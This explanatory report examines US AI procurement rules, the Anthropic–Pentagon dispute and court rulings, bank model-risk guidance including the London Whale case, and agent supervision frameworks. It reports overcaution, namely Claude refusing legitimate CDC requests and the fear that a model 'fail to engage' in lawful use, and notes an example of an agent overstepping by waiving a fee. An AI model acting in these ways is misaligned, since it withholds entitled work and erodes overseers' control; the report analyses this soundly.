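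An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Under the principles in GSA's March draft, a system had to answer factual questions truthfully and be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft dropped the reference to diversity but made the duty stricter by requiring contractors to ensure that the model met the principles, not just to try.

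The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government contractors, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no available LLM can guarantee true answers and that "neutral, nonpartisan" has no objective test. It was right on both points. Under the proposed clause, a contractor could have lost its contract and had to pay to remove the system because an official disliked the system's answers.

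The final clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors can comply with this, but agencies will find it hard to enforce, because a contractor may still have made reasonable efforts even if its model gets a third of its answers wrong. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change as recognition that the earlier requirement was unworkable. Will also reports that the government can still request documentation about the unbiased principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means.

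### Changes, tests and suspension

A vendor can replace or retrain a model after an agency has tested it, so the agency needs notice of changes. All three versions give a contractor seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate. In the drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never tested its product might have had nothing to report. The March draft would also have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. This trial period is more useful than a notice because the agency can rerun its tests while the old version is still available.

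The government can also test a model itself. The March draft let it do so at any time, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. The final clause reserves a right to run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to use widely available evaluation methods rather than secret ones. Keeping the questions secret is sensible, since a vendor that has seen them can train its model to answer them. But the agency could still tell the vendor what the test measures and what score the model needs, which would make it easier to dispute a suspension or fix the fault.

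### A clause mostly about data

Most of the final clause is about data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the government owns its own data and anything a contractor develops specifically for it. Contractors can't train models on government data without authorisation. They must keep it separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends and report relevant security incidents within 72 hours. These are proper requirements because someone can check whether a contractor met them, but the clause has no comparable requirement for performance, such as a maximum error rate.

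The final clause also leaves out many of the systems that make decisions about people. The March draft would have covered a fraud score or a face-matching app, but the final clause doesn't, because these tools usually don't involve an LLM.

Neither GSA nor OMB requires an agency to set a numerical limit on an LLM's errors, but the agency can set one in its own order. For example, a veterans' hospital buying an LLM to summarise patients' records could specify that no more than 1 in 100 summaries may omit a current medicine. Staff would compare 1,000 summaries with the full records before launch and repeat the check whenever the vendor reported a change. If too many summaries failed, the hospital could use GSA's clause to suspend the product. If the use was high-impact, OMB's rules would also require an official to accept the remaining risk in writing.

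### What contractors objected to and what they won

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and made substantial concessions to contractors. The June draft would have applied in many cases where a contractor's own staff used an LLM for drafting or research, but the final clause generally exempts such internal tools. GSA also agreed that contractors keep ownership of their existing products and of general improvements that do not draw on government data. The draft would have required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours, but according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause requires them to report only material violations.

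One of the coalition's objections was to a rule in the June draft that required contractors to prevent their staff from viewing government data, which the draft defined to include the model's outputs. Consultants hired by an agency to analyse something with an LLM have to read those outputs, so the rule would stop them from doing the work they are paid for.

Contractors also got the limits on foreign technology loosened. The March draft banned AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. Software companies often build on open-source code from many countries and can't always trace its origin, so the ban could have excluded a lot of American products. GSA removed the ban in June. Under the final clause, contractors must maximise their use of US systems and disclose any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.

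The clause still overrides a seller's commercial terms, and the government's right to suspend use became broader. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which let it take effect on 19 October before a formal rulemaking. That rulemaking will include another round of public comments, so contractors may yet win more concessions.

### Answering for someone else's model

Many government contractors resell a model that another company built, or add their own search function, instructions and user interface to it. The coalition argues that these contractors cannot take responsibility for the model. Developers offer standard terms that a reseller cannot negotiate, and do not sign compliance statements for individual contracts. A reseller may not learn that a model has changed unless the developer publishes release notes. The Business Software Alliance adds that contractors usually have no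 contractual leverage over developers. Three senators raised a related concern in a letter to GSA in June.

GSA eased contractors' duty to check subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors must still use "best efforts" to do so, but they can rely on the subcontractors' signed statements and existing audits. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors remain responsible for meeting the requirements even when they don't control the underlying model.

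The clause ties subcontractors' duties to data, which was one of the changes industry had requested. Nvidia, the chipmaker, wrote that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". This works well for confidentiality, because a company that never receives government data can't leak it, but less well for accuracy, which depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. If a model runs entirely on a contractor's servers, its developer may never handle government data and would then have no duties under the clause.

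A reseller can find out how its own product performs, although the contractors are right that it can't describe training data it has never seen or promise that a developer won't change a model. The coalition accepts that a contractor can document its instructions to the model, check its search function and sample the outputs. A reseller could also ask its product the same 200 questions every week, which would reveal many harmful changes whether or not the developer announced them. If the results got worse, it could switch to another model. It could charge enough to cover the risk of paying for a failure, and the 25% cap makes that cost easier to estimate.

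The coalition wanted GSA to excuse contractors who fell short because a developer refused to cooperate. That goes too far, because neither the developer nor the reseller would be accountable, and the agency would bear the risk despite having the least information of the three. The coalition also proposed a much better alternative, in which GSA would negotiate terms directly with the main developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. Developers would then be responsible to the government for their models, and resellers for the products they built on them. GSA would need to update the list whenever a developer changed its terms, and small developers might struggle to get onto it.

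## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

GSA drafted its licence for "any lawful Government purpose" shortly after Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had refused a similar term. Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a person's approval. In March 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Two courts have since ruled on the exclusion under different laws and reached opposite results.

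### From a $200 million agreement to an exclusion

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and develop weapons, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

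In the autumn of 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Meanwhile, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance,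 the law or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael later cited the incident as a reason for distrust.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

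Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

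### Two kinds of unreliability

On reliability, Anthropic argued that large language models can misjudge a situation in ways their developers did not intend. A person who reviews each output may catch the error, but a fully autonomous weapon has no such reviewer, and nobody can reverse a strike. Amodei told Michael that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations.

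The base-rate problem strengthens this argument. Suppose an autonomous weapon examines 1,000 vehicles, 10 military and 990 civilian, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would attack about 10 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. But Lin quotes no error rate from the emails, and "not reliable enough" is hard to check without knowing what rate would be acceptable.

Anthropic's case against mass surveillance was only partly about reliability. The company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a kind of error. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, an objection that would apply even if Claude never made a mistake.

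The department was worried about refusals because Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and nobody can list them all in advance. A commander who plans around a system needs it to work when it is needed. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Michael testified that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. There would hardly be time for that call if a missile were two minutes away, though it might be acceptable for an operation planned weeks ahead.

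Claude had already refused some government requests in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the military had a separate version, Claude Gov, so the episode is weak evidence about how Claude would behave in a war. It does show that a restriction designed for the public can obstruct a legitimate government user.

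The department initially claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not see the department's requests or alter a model after delivery. The government then stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change the next version. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before use, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The department's best reply is that Anthropic had openly said it would keep its limits on how Claude could be used, so the department had more reason to expect refusals from Claude than from a model whose maker had accepted all lawful uses.

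The department could have measured much of this risk. If it ran 3,000 realistic requests on the exact version it planned to use, and Claude refused none of them, it could be about 95% confident that Claude would refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar requests. It would have to repeat the test for each new version, and it would learn little about situations unlike those it had tested. A similar test of target recognition could have measured the risk that worried Anthropic.

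### Who decides what a tool may do

Good test results would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about who should decide the permitted uses. In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's two limits would not have blocked anything the department was planning. The two sides still disagreed because Anthropic did not want to rely on the department's present intentions and the department did not want to give a company a say over its future decisions.

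The department claims authority over military uses of AI on democratic grounds, because voters choose the president and Congress can restrict what the military does, while nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden missions, officers would have to check which software allowed which operation. Joel Thayer, who filed a court brief supporting the department, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of essential military AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

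Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed the narrower right to decide which uses it would sell its product for. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" has to trust the buyer's view of the law, at least until a court considers the matter, and courts seldom review classified operations. Australian officials, for example, ran Robodebt for four years on a rule that turned out to be unlawful. A supplier willing to refuse can be a useful check on such a buyer, but it chooses its own values and can change them whenever it likes, and the public has no vote on them.

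These two claims are compatible, since the department can decide how it fights while leaving Anthropic to decide what it sells. When a buyer and a seller can't agree on terms, they normally part, and Hegseth and Amodei had both said they were prepared to do so. The lawsuits arose because the government went further and designated Anthropic a security risk.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because challenges under § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing, because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts issued their final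 rulings a month apart.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | § 3252, enacted in 2010 | § 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
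| Must they have bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks. She reasoned that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary, and that the department had no specific basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model.

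She also found that the department had skipped important safeguards. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo dated the first working day after Hegseth announced the result. A negotiator in a heated dispute is poorly placed to judge whether the other side can be trusted, even if the judgement is right.

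The memo also contained evidence of retaliation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to stop contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier.

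In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote for a majority that included Judge Neomi Rao. They held that a person can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, so they judged Anthropic by what it did to the product rather than by its motive. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how the product functions. RedState quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt that the company acts "with noble intentions". He also accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under § 3252, because Congress had used the word "adversary" there.

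Section 4713 also requires the department to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic argued that the department could have ended its contracts instead. According to the National Law Review, the majority thought that ending them for the same stated reasons would have damaged the company's reputation just as much. The majority also let the department choose a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of every system that used Claude.

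The judges disagreed about retaliation, and the wording of the two laws doesn't explain why. Katsas emphasised that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the department acted when the company refused the term. Lin emphasised that Anthropic had held to the same limits for two years while the department praised its work, and that talk of a supply chain risk began only after the argument became public.

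The contract dispute is enough to explain why the department stopped using Claude. It explains less well why the president's order covered agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. Lin had to judge those wider orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, for which the government had a stronger case.

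### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. At the hearing in May, she said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that "or otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". On that reading, the law covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from hostile actors, and that an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not one. She warned that a contractor with such restrictions must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

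The majority's reading covers a great deal of ordinary software, although the majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "adversary" in 2010. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying, and so could "deny" the government access. A developer who can send out updates could "manipulate" a program. An agency would still have to find in writing that excluding such a company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work. The second finding is easier to make now that the court has accepted delay and cost as reasons for cutting ties completely.

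### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, through either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the petition raises four questions, about the meaning of the law, its requirements for notice and response, constitutional due process and retaliation. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

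The government opposed the petition on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The court had announced no decision by early December 2026.

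In the meantime, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the § 3252 designation and the wider bans, but the § 4713 designation still applies. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department, and it is not always clear what counts as such work. An accounting program that contains Claude might support a defence contract indirectly, so some contractors may decide to remove Anthropic's products altogether.

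On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a broader description than the two limits in the court rulings. He also said the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Other parts of the government have been less wary, and Lin cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

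### What a seller can achieve by refusing

Other AI developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Amodei reportedly told Anthropic's staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater", though that is a competitor's opinion. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

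Anthropic could control what the military did with Claude, but these alternatives meant the department could give the same task to another company's model. A limit set by one seller works best when the buyer has no other supplier, which is also when the buyer has most reason to resent it. The other company's model may recognise targets better or worse than Claude, and Anthropic's refusal does not affect its accuracy.

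Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The company estimated that the government's actions together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026, yet it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A firm that earned most of its income from the Pentagon could not take that risk, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling such firms will probably accept whatever terms they are offered. If such a firm knows of a fault in its product that should rule out a particular use, it would do better to report the measured error rate to the Pentagon than to write a prohibition into the contract, because the Pentagon could then decide for itself based on the evidence.

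Congress could settle the argument over authority by writing Anthropic's two limits into law or by voting them down. Either decision would apply to every supplier, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. The courts have not decided how often a model may mistake a civilian for a target, or refuse a lawful order, before the Pentagon has to stop using it.

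## How banks check models under their supervisors' guidance

Since 2011, American supervisors have asked banks to decide how much error they will accept from a model and what to do when the error exceeds that limit. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. According to a commentary in American Banker, banks relied before the 2008 financial crisis on models that underestimated how losses would accumulate together in a severe downturn, and too few people challenged those models.

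Under SR 11-7, banks set performance requirements for each model, because supervisors could not write one standard for both a mortgage model and a fraud detector. People independent of the builders had to be able to challenge the model and get it changed. The board and senior management were responsible for the whole process, including for models bought from vendors. Supervisors replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with looser guidance that keeps most of these steps.

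### One loan model from start to finish

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The guidance lets each bank decide who does what, but a large bank might divide the work like this.

| Step | What happens to the loan model | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The bank records the model, its owner and its use | Risk managers can stop staff from using an unlisted model |
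| Purpose | The lending department states which loans and applicants the model is for | The head of lending can reject a target that does not suit the business |
| Testing | Developers try it on loans made later than the ones they trained it on | Developers and lending staff can send it back |
| Validation | A separate team checks the data, assumptions and results, and finds very few self-employed borrowers in the data | The validators can withhold their approval |
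| Approval | A risk committee allows the model for salaried applicants only, on loans up to $20,000 | The committee, or the executives above it |
| Monitoring | Staff compare predicted defaults with actual ones | The validators can demand a repair |
| Withdrawal | The bank returns to its previous model | The committee can end the model's use over the lending department's objections |

The bank also needs a limit on how far the actual default rate can exceed the predicted rate, such as one percentage point. If it makes 10,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 4%, it expects 400 defaults and tolerates up to 500. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 40 if borrowers defaulted independently of one another. So if 560 default, the bank should recalibrate or withdraw the model. Defaults take months to appear, so staff would also watch for early missed payments.

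This check misses applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, because the bank sees outcomes only for people it lent to. The bank could find some of these mistakes by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off, but some would default and it has little financial reason to try. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are the bank's own losses, misstated accounts and poor decisions. Fair-lending law protects applicants from discrimination, but a model can be wrong about people without discriminating.

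The revised guidance keeps SR 11-7's central idea, "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. Under the guidance, banks should also validate a vendor's model, even if the vendor withholds the code, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model had no equivalent guidance from a supervisor.

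### A new risk model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group when it lost more than $6.2 billion in the first nine months of 2012, so the case is a good test of independent validation under pressure. The loss came from credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Bruno Iksil traded them in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which was supposed to manage spare cash while minimising risk.

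The model was statistical and used no machine learning. It calculated value at risk (VaR), here the loss that the office should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office went over its VaR limit four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which appeared to halve the VaR immediately, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that the new model gave an average VaR of $67 million for the quarter, while the old one gave $129 million.

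JPMorgan's own 129-page report, published in January 2013, explains how its reviewers came to approve a new value-at-risk (VaR) model. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before and had too little support, according to a passage quoted by the consultant Henrico Dolfing (2024). He also reported to a trader, who emailed him on 23 January 2012 to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result, according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error Using Excel*. They did only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past predictions with actual results, and did not compare the new model with the old one.

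The reviewers noticed that staff had to copy and paste data between spreadsheets. They said the office should automate this but approved the model anyway, and the office had still not automated it when the losses came to light.

The worst spreadsheet error concerned hazard rates, which are estimates of how likely companies are to default. The model needed to know how much these rates usually moved. The developer meant to calculate each relative change as

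(new rate − old rate) / average of the two rates,

but the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead. The sum is twice the average, so every change affected by the error came out half as large as it should have. A rise from 2% to 3% is a 40% change by the intended formula and 20% by the one in the spreadsheet.

The bank thought the error had probably halved the volatility the model detected, but could not say how much of the fall in VaR it explained. GlobalCapital notes that both models gave a VaR of $60 million for the first quarter of 2011, so the error can't have halved every result. Perhaps it affected only some calculations, or other changes offset it.

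A fairly simple back-test would have revealed the problem. If the true risk was twice the reported figure and daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed the VaR on about one day in five instead of one in 20, or about 12 times in 60 trading days instead of three. The reviewers could have run both models on the office's current positions using past market prices, without waiting for new losses. Even without a back-test, comparing the two models would have shown that their estimates differed by a factor of two, and someone should have explained that difference before the bank retired the old model.

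JPMorgan's reviewers sat outside the trading office, but in practice the office set their timetable. The website Forensic Legibility also identifies a conflict of interest: the office that had broken its limit was allowed to propose a new way of measuring compliance. A bank could remove much of the temptation by requiring any model that relaxes a limit to run beside the old one for three months, with the old limit still in force. An office whose old model was too cautious would lose some profitable trades during those months, but that is a smaller problem than letting traders choose how to measure their own risk.

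A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses found that the bank had told its supervisor, the OCC, about the broken limit and the coming change of model, but that the OCC did not follow up. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers might therefore have ignored a correct VaR figure as well.

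Financial Advisor reported that JPMorgan Chase halved the pay of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC imposed consent orders on the bank. According to the bank, the orders required many of the changes its own reviews had recommended.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the revised guidance on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

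The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new definition of a model is narrower. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Like OMB's definition of AI, it would therefore not cover MiDAS or Robodebt. It still covers ordinary machine learning, such as the loan model above.

Supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. But a validator who wants to block a profitable model can no longer warn colleagues that examiners will criticise the bank for departing from the guidance. At JPMorgan, where traders were pressing for approval, the reviewers needed more outside support.

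Some other changes also look unwise in light of that case. A bank may now use a model before validating it if there is "an urgent business need" and the bank considers extra controls, such as limits on use. An office that has just exceeded its risk limit is likely to consider its need urgent. The revised text also gives the board of directors no specific role. But it says that the quality of validation depends on rigour, not organisational structure, and JPMorgan's experience supports that.

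### Generative AI and agents

The revised guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as moving money. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

Without waiting for new rules, examiners were asking about AI in every bank examination by June, according to a source in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that in October they wanted to know who approves an AI agent's actions, whether the bank can trace those actions afterwards and how it would shut the agent down.

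The OCC published its own framework for examiners on 4 November, titled *Super Intelligence*, the federal government's new name for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes a useful idea in it about specifications. A bank may state an agent's purpose in testable terms, including what it may do alone and when it must stop and ask a person. If the agent does something else, the bank may treat that as a failure of control even if the result was reasonable. For example, a customer-service agent with no authority to waive fees has failed if it waives one, even if the customer deserved the waiver.

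The framework grades systems by the harm they could do and how freely they act. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers, from tools under human control that handle no customer or financial data to highly autonomous systems that could affect customers or finances. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that drafts internal memos. This corrects a weakness in the April guidance, which excludes some software because it is simple, regardless of the damage it could do.

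A bank would have to retest an agent after each update, as with the models that federal agencies buy. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that an agent may also give different answers to the same question, so the bank would have to ask each question several times.

### A named manager in the UK

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

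The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, addresses model risk in a policy called SS1/23, in force since May 2024. A bank that uses its own approved models to calculate how much capital it needs should give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk. The policy also covers wider decision-support tools and AI components, according to Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*.

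The regulator has already applied the regime to a technology failure, though not one involving a model. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not get into them. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, partly because he had not obtained enough assurance that the company running the platform was ready. Officials who sign for the remaining risk of a US agency's system, and hospital managers who switch on a vendor's model, should also have to ask whether they have this kind of assurance.

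Personal responsibility gives managers a strong reason to ask for evidence, but also a reason to collect documents that will look good in an investigation. A manager who could be fined for approving a bad model but never for rejecting a good one may also be too cautious. Requiring only reasonable steps reduces both problems, since managers don't have to guarantee that a model will work.

### Better models or more paperwork

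Outsiders can't easily tell whether either approach makes models more accurate, because banks rarely publish validation reports and supervisors keep examination findings confidential. Some of the evidence comes from the banks themselves. In research by Moody's and Risk.net, 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks described their model governance as mature, meaning they had a central inventory, a way of ranking models, independent validation and oversight. A bank can have all of these and still approve a faulty spreadsheet. Britain's regulator reported in 2020 that most firms it surveyed thought the Senior Managers Regime had improved behaviour, which is encouraging, but this is also the opinion of the firms being regulated.

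Supervisors could collect better evidence by asking large banks, which already keep model inventories, to report how many models their validators rejected or restricted last year and how many live models missed their own performance requirements. Supervisors could publish the totals without naming any bank. If validators rejected almost nothing, either the developers' models were very good or the validation was a formality. The number of live models that missed their requirements would help supervisors tell which.

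Banks complain that the checks consume staff time and delay useful systems. A small bank may have only one person who understands its models, and revalidating a simple, stable model every year often finds no problems. In October 2025 the OCC said it would no longer criticise a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validates its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). A second commentary in American Banker argues that SR 11-7 dealt with the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also covers the risk of not using models. For example, customers have weaker protection against fraud while a bank spends a year approving a better fraud detector.

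The industry publicly asked for fairly modest changes. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked regulators to clarify how existing guidance applied to AI and preferred "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to a comprehensive overhaul. Supervisors have gone further, and in September 2026 they proposed loosening their guidance on vendors as well. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, they explained that some banks had read the 2023 version as prescriptive and applied heightened oversight to every supplier, whatever the risk.

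Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged supervisors to rescind policies that curb examiners' powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. She believes these policies leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

Both sides could get much of what they want if supervisors matched the checks to the stakes. A small bank could check a stable model every three years, while a large bank would have to validate a model before using it to set a risk limit or decide who gets a loan. Examiners would need to be able to criticise a bank solely for skipping that validation, which the April guidance says they will not do.

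## How the EU AI Act divides the task between law and technical standards

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is binding law, unlike the American guidance on bank models, which supervisors now say they will not criticise a bank for ignoring. A company that breaks the Act's rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum for any system. In practice, the developer decides what is appropriate, with help from technical standards that private organisations write.

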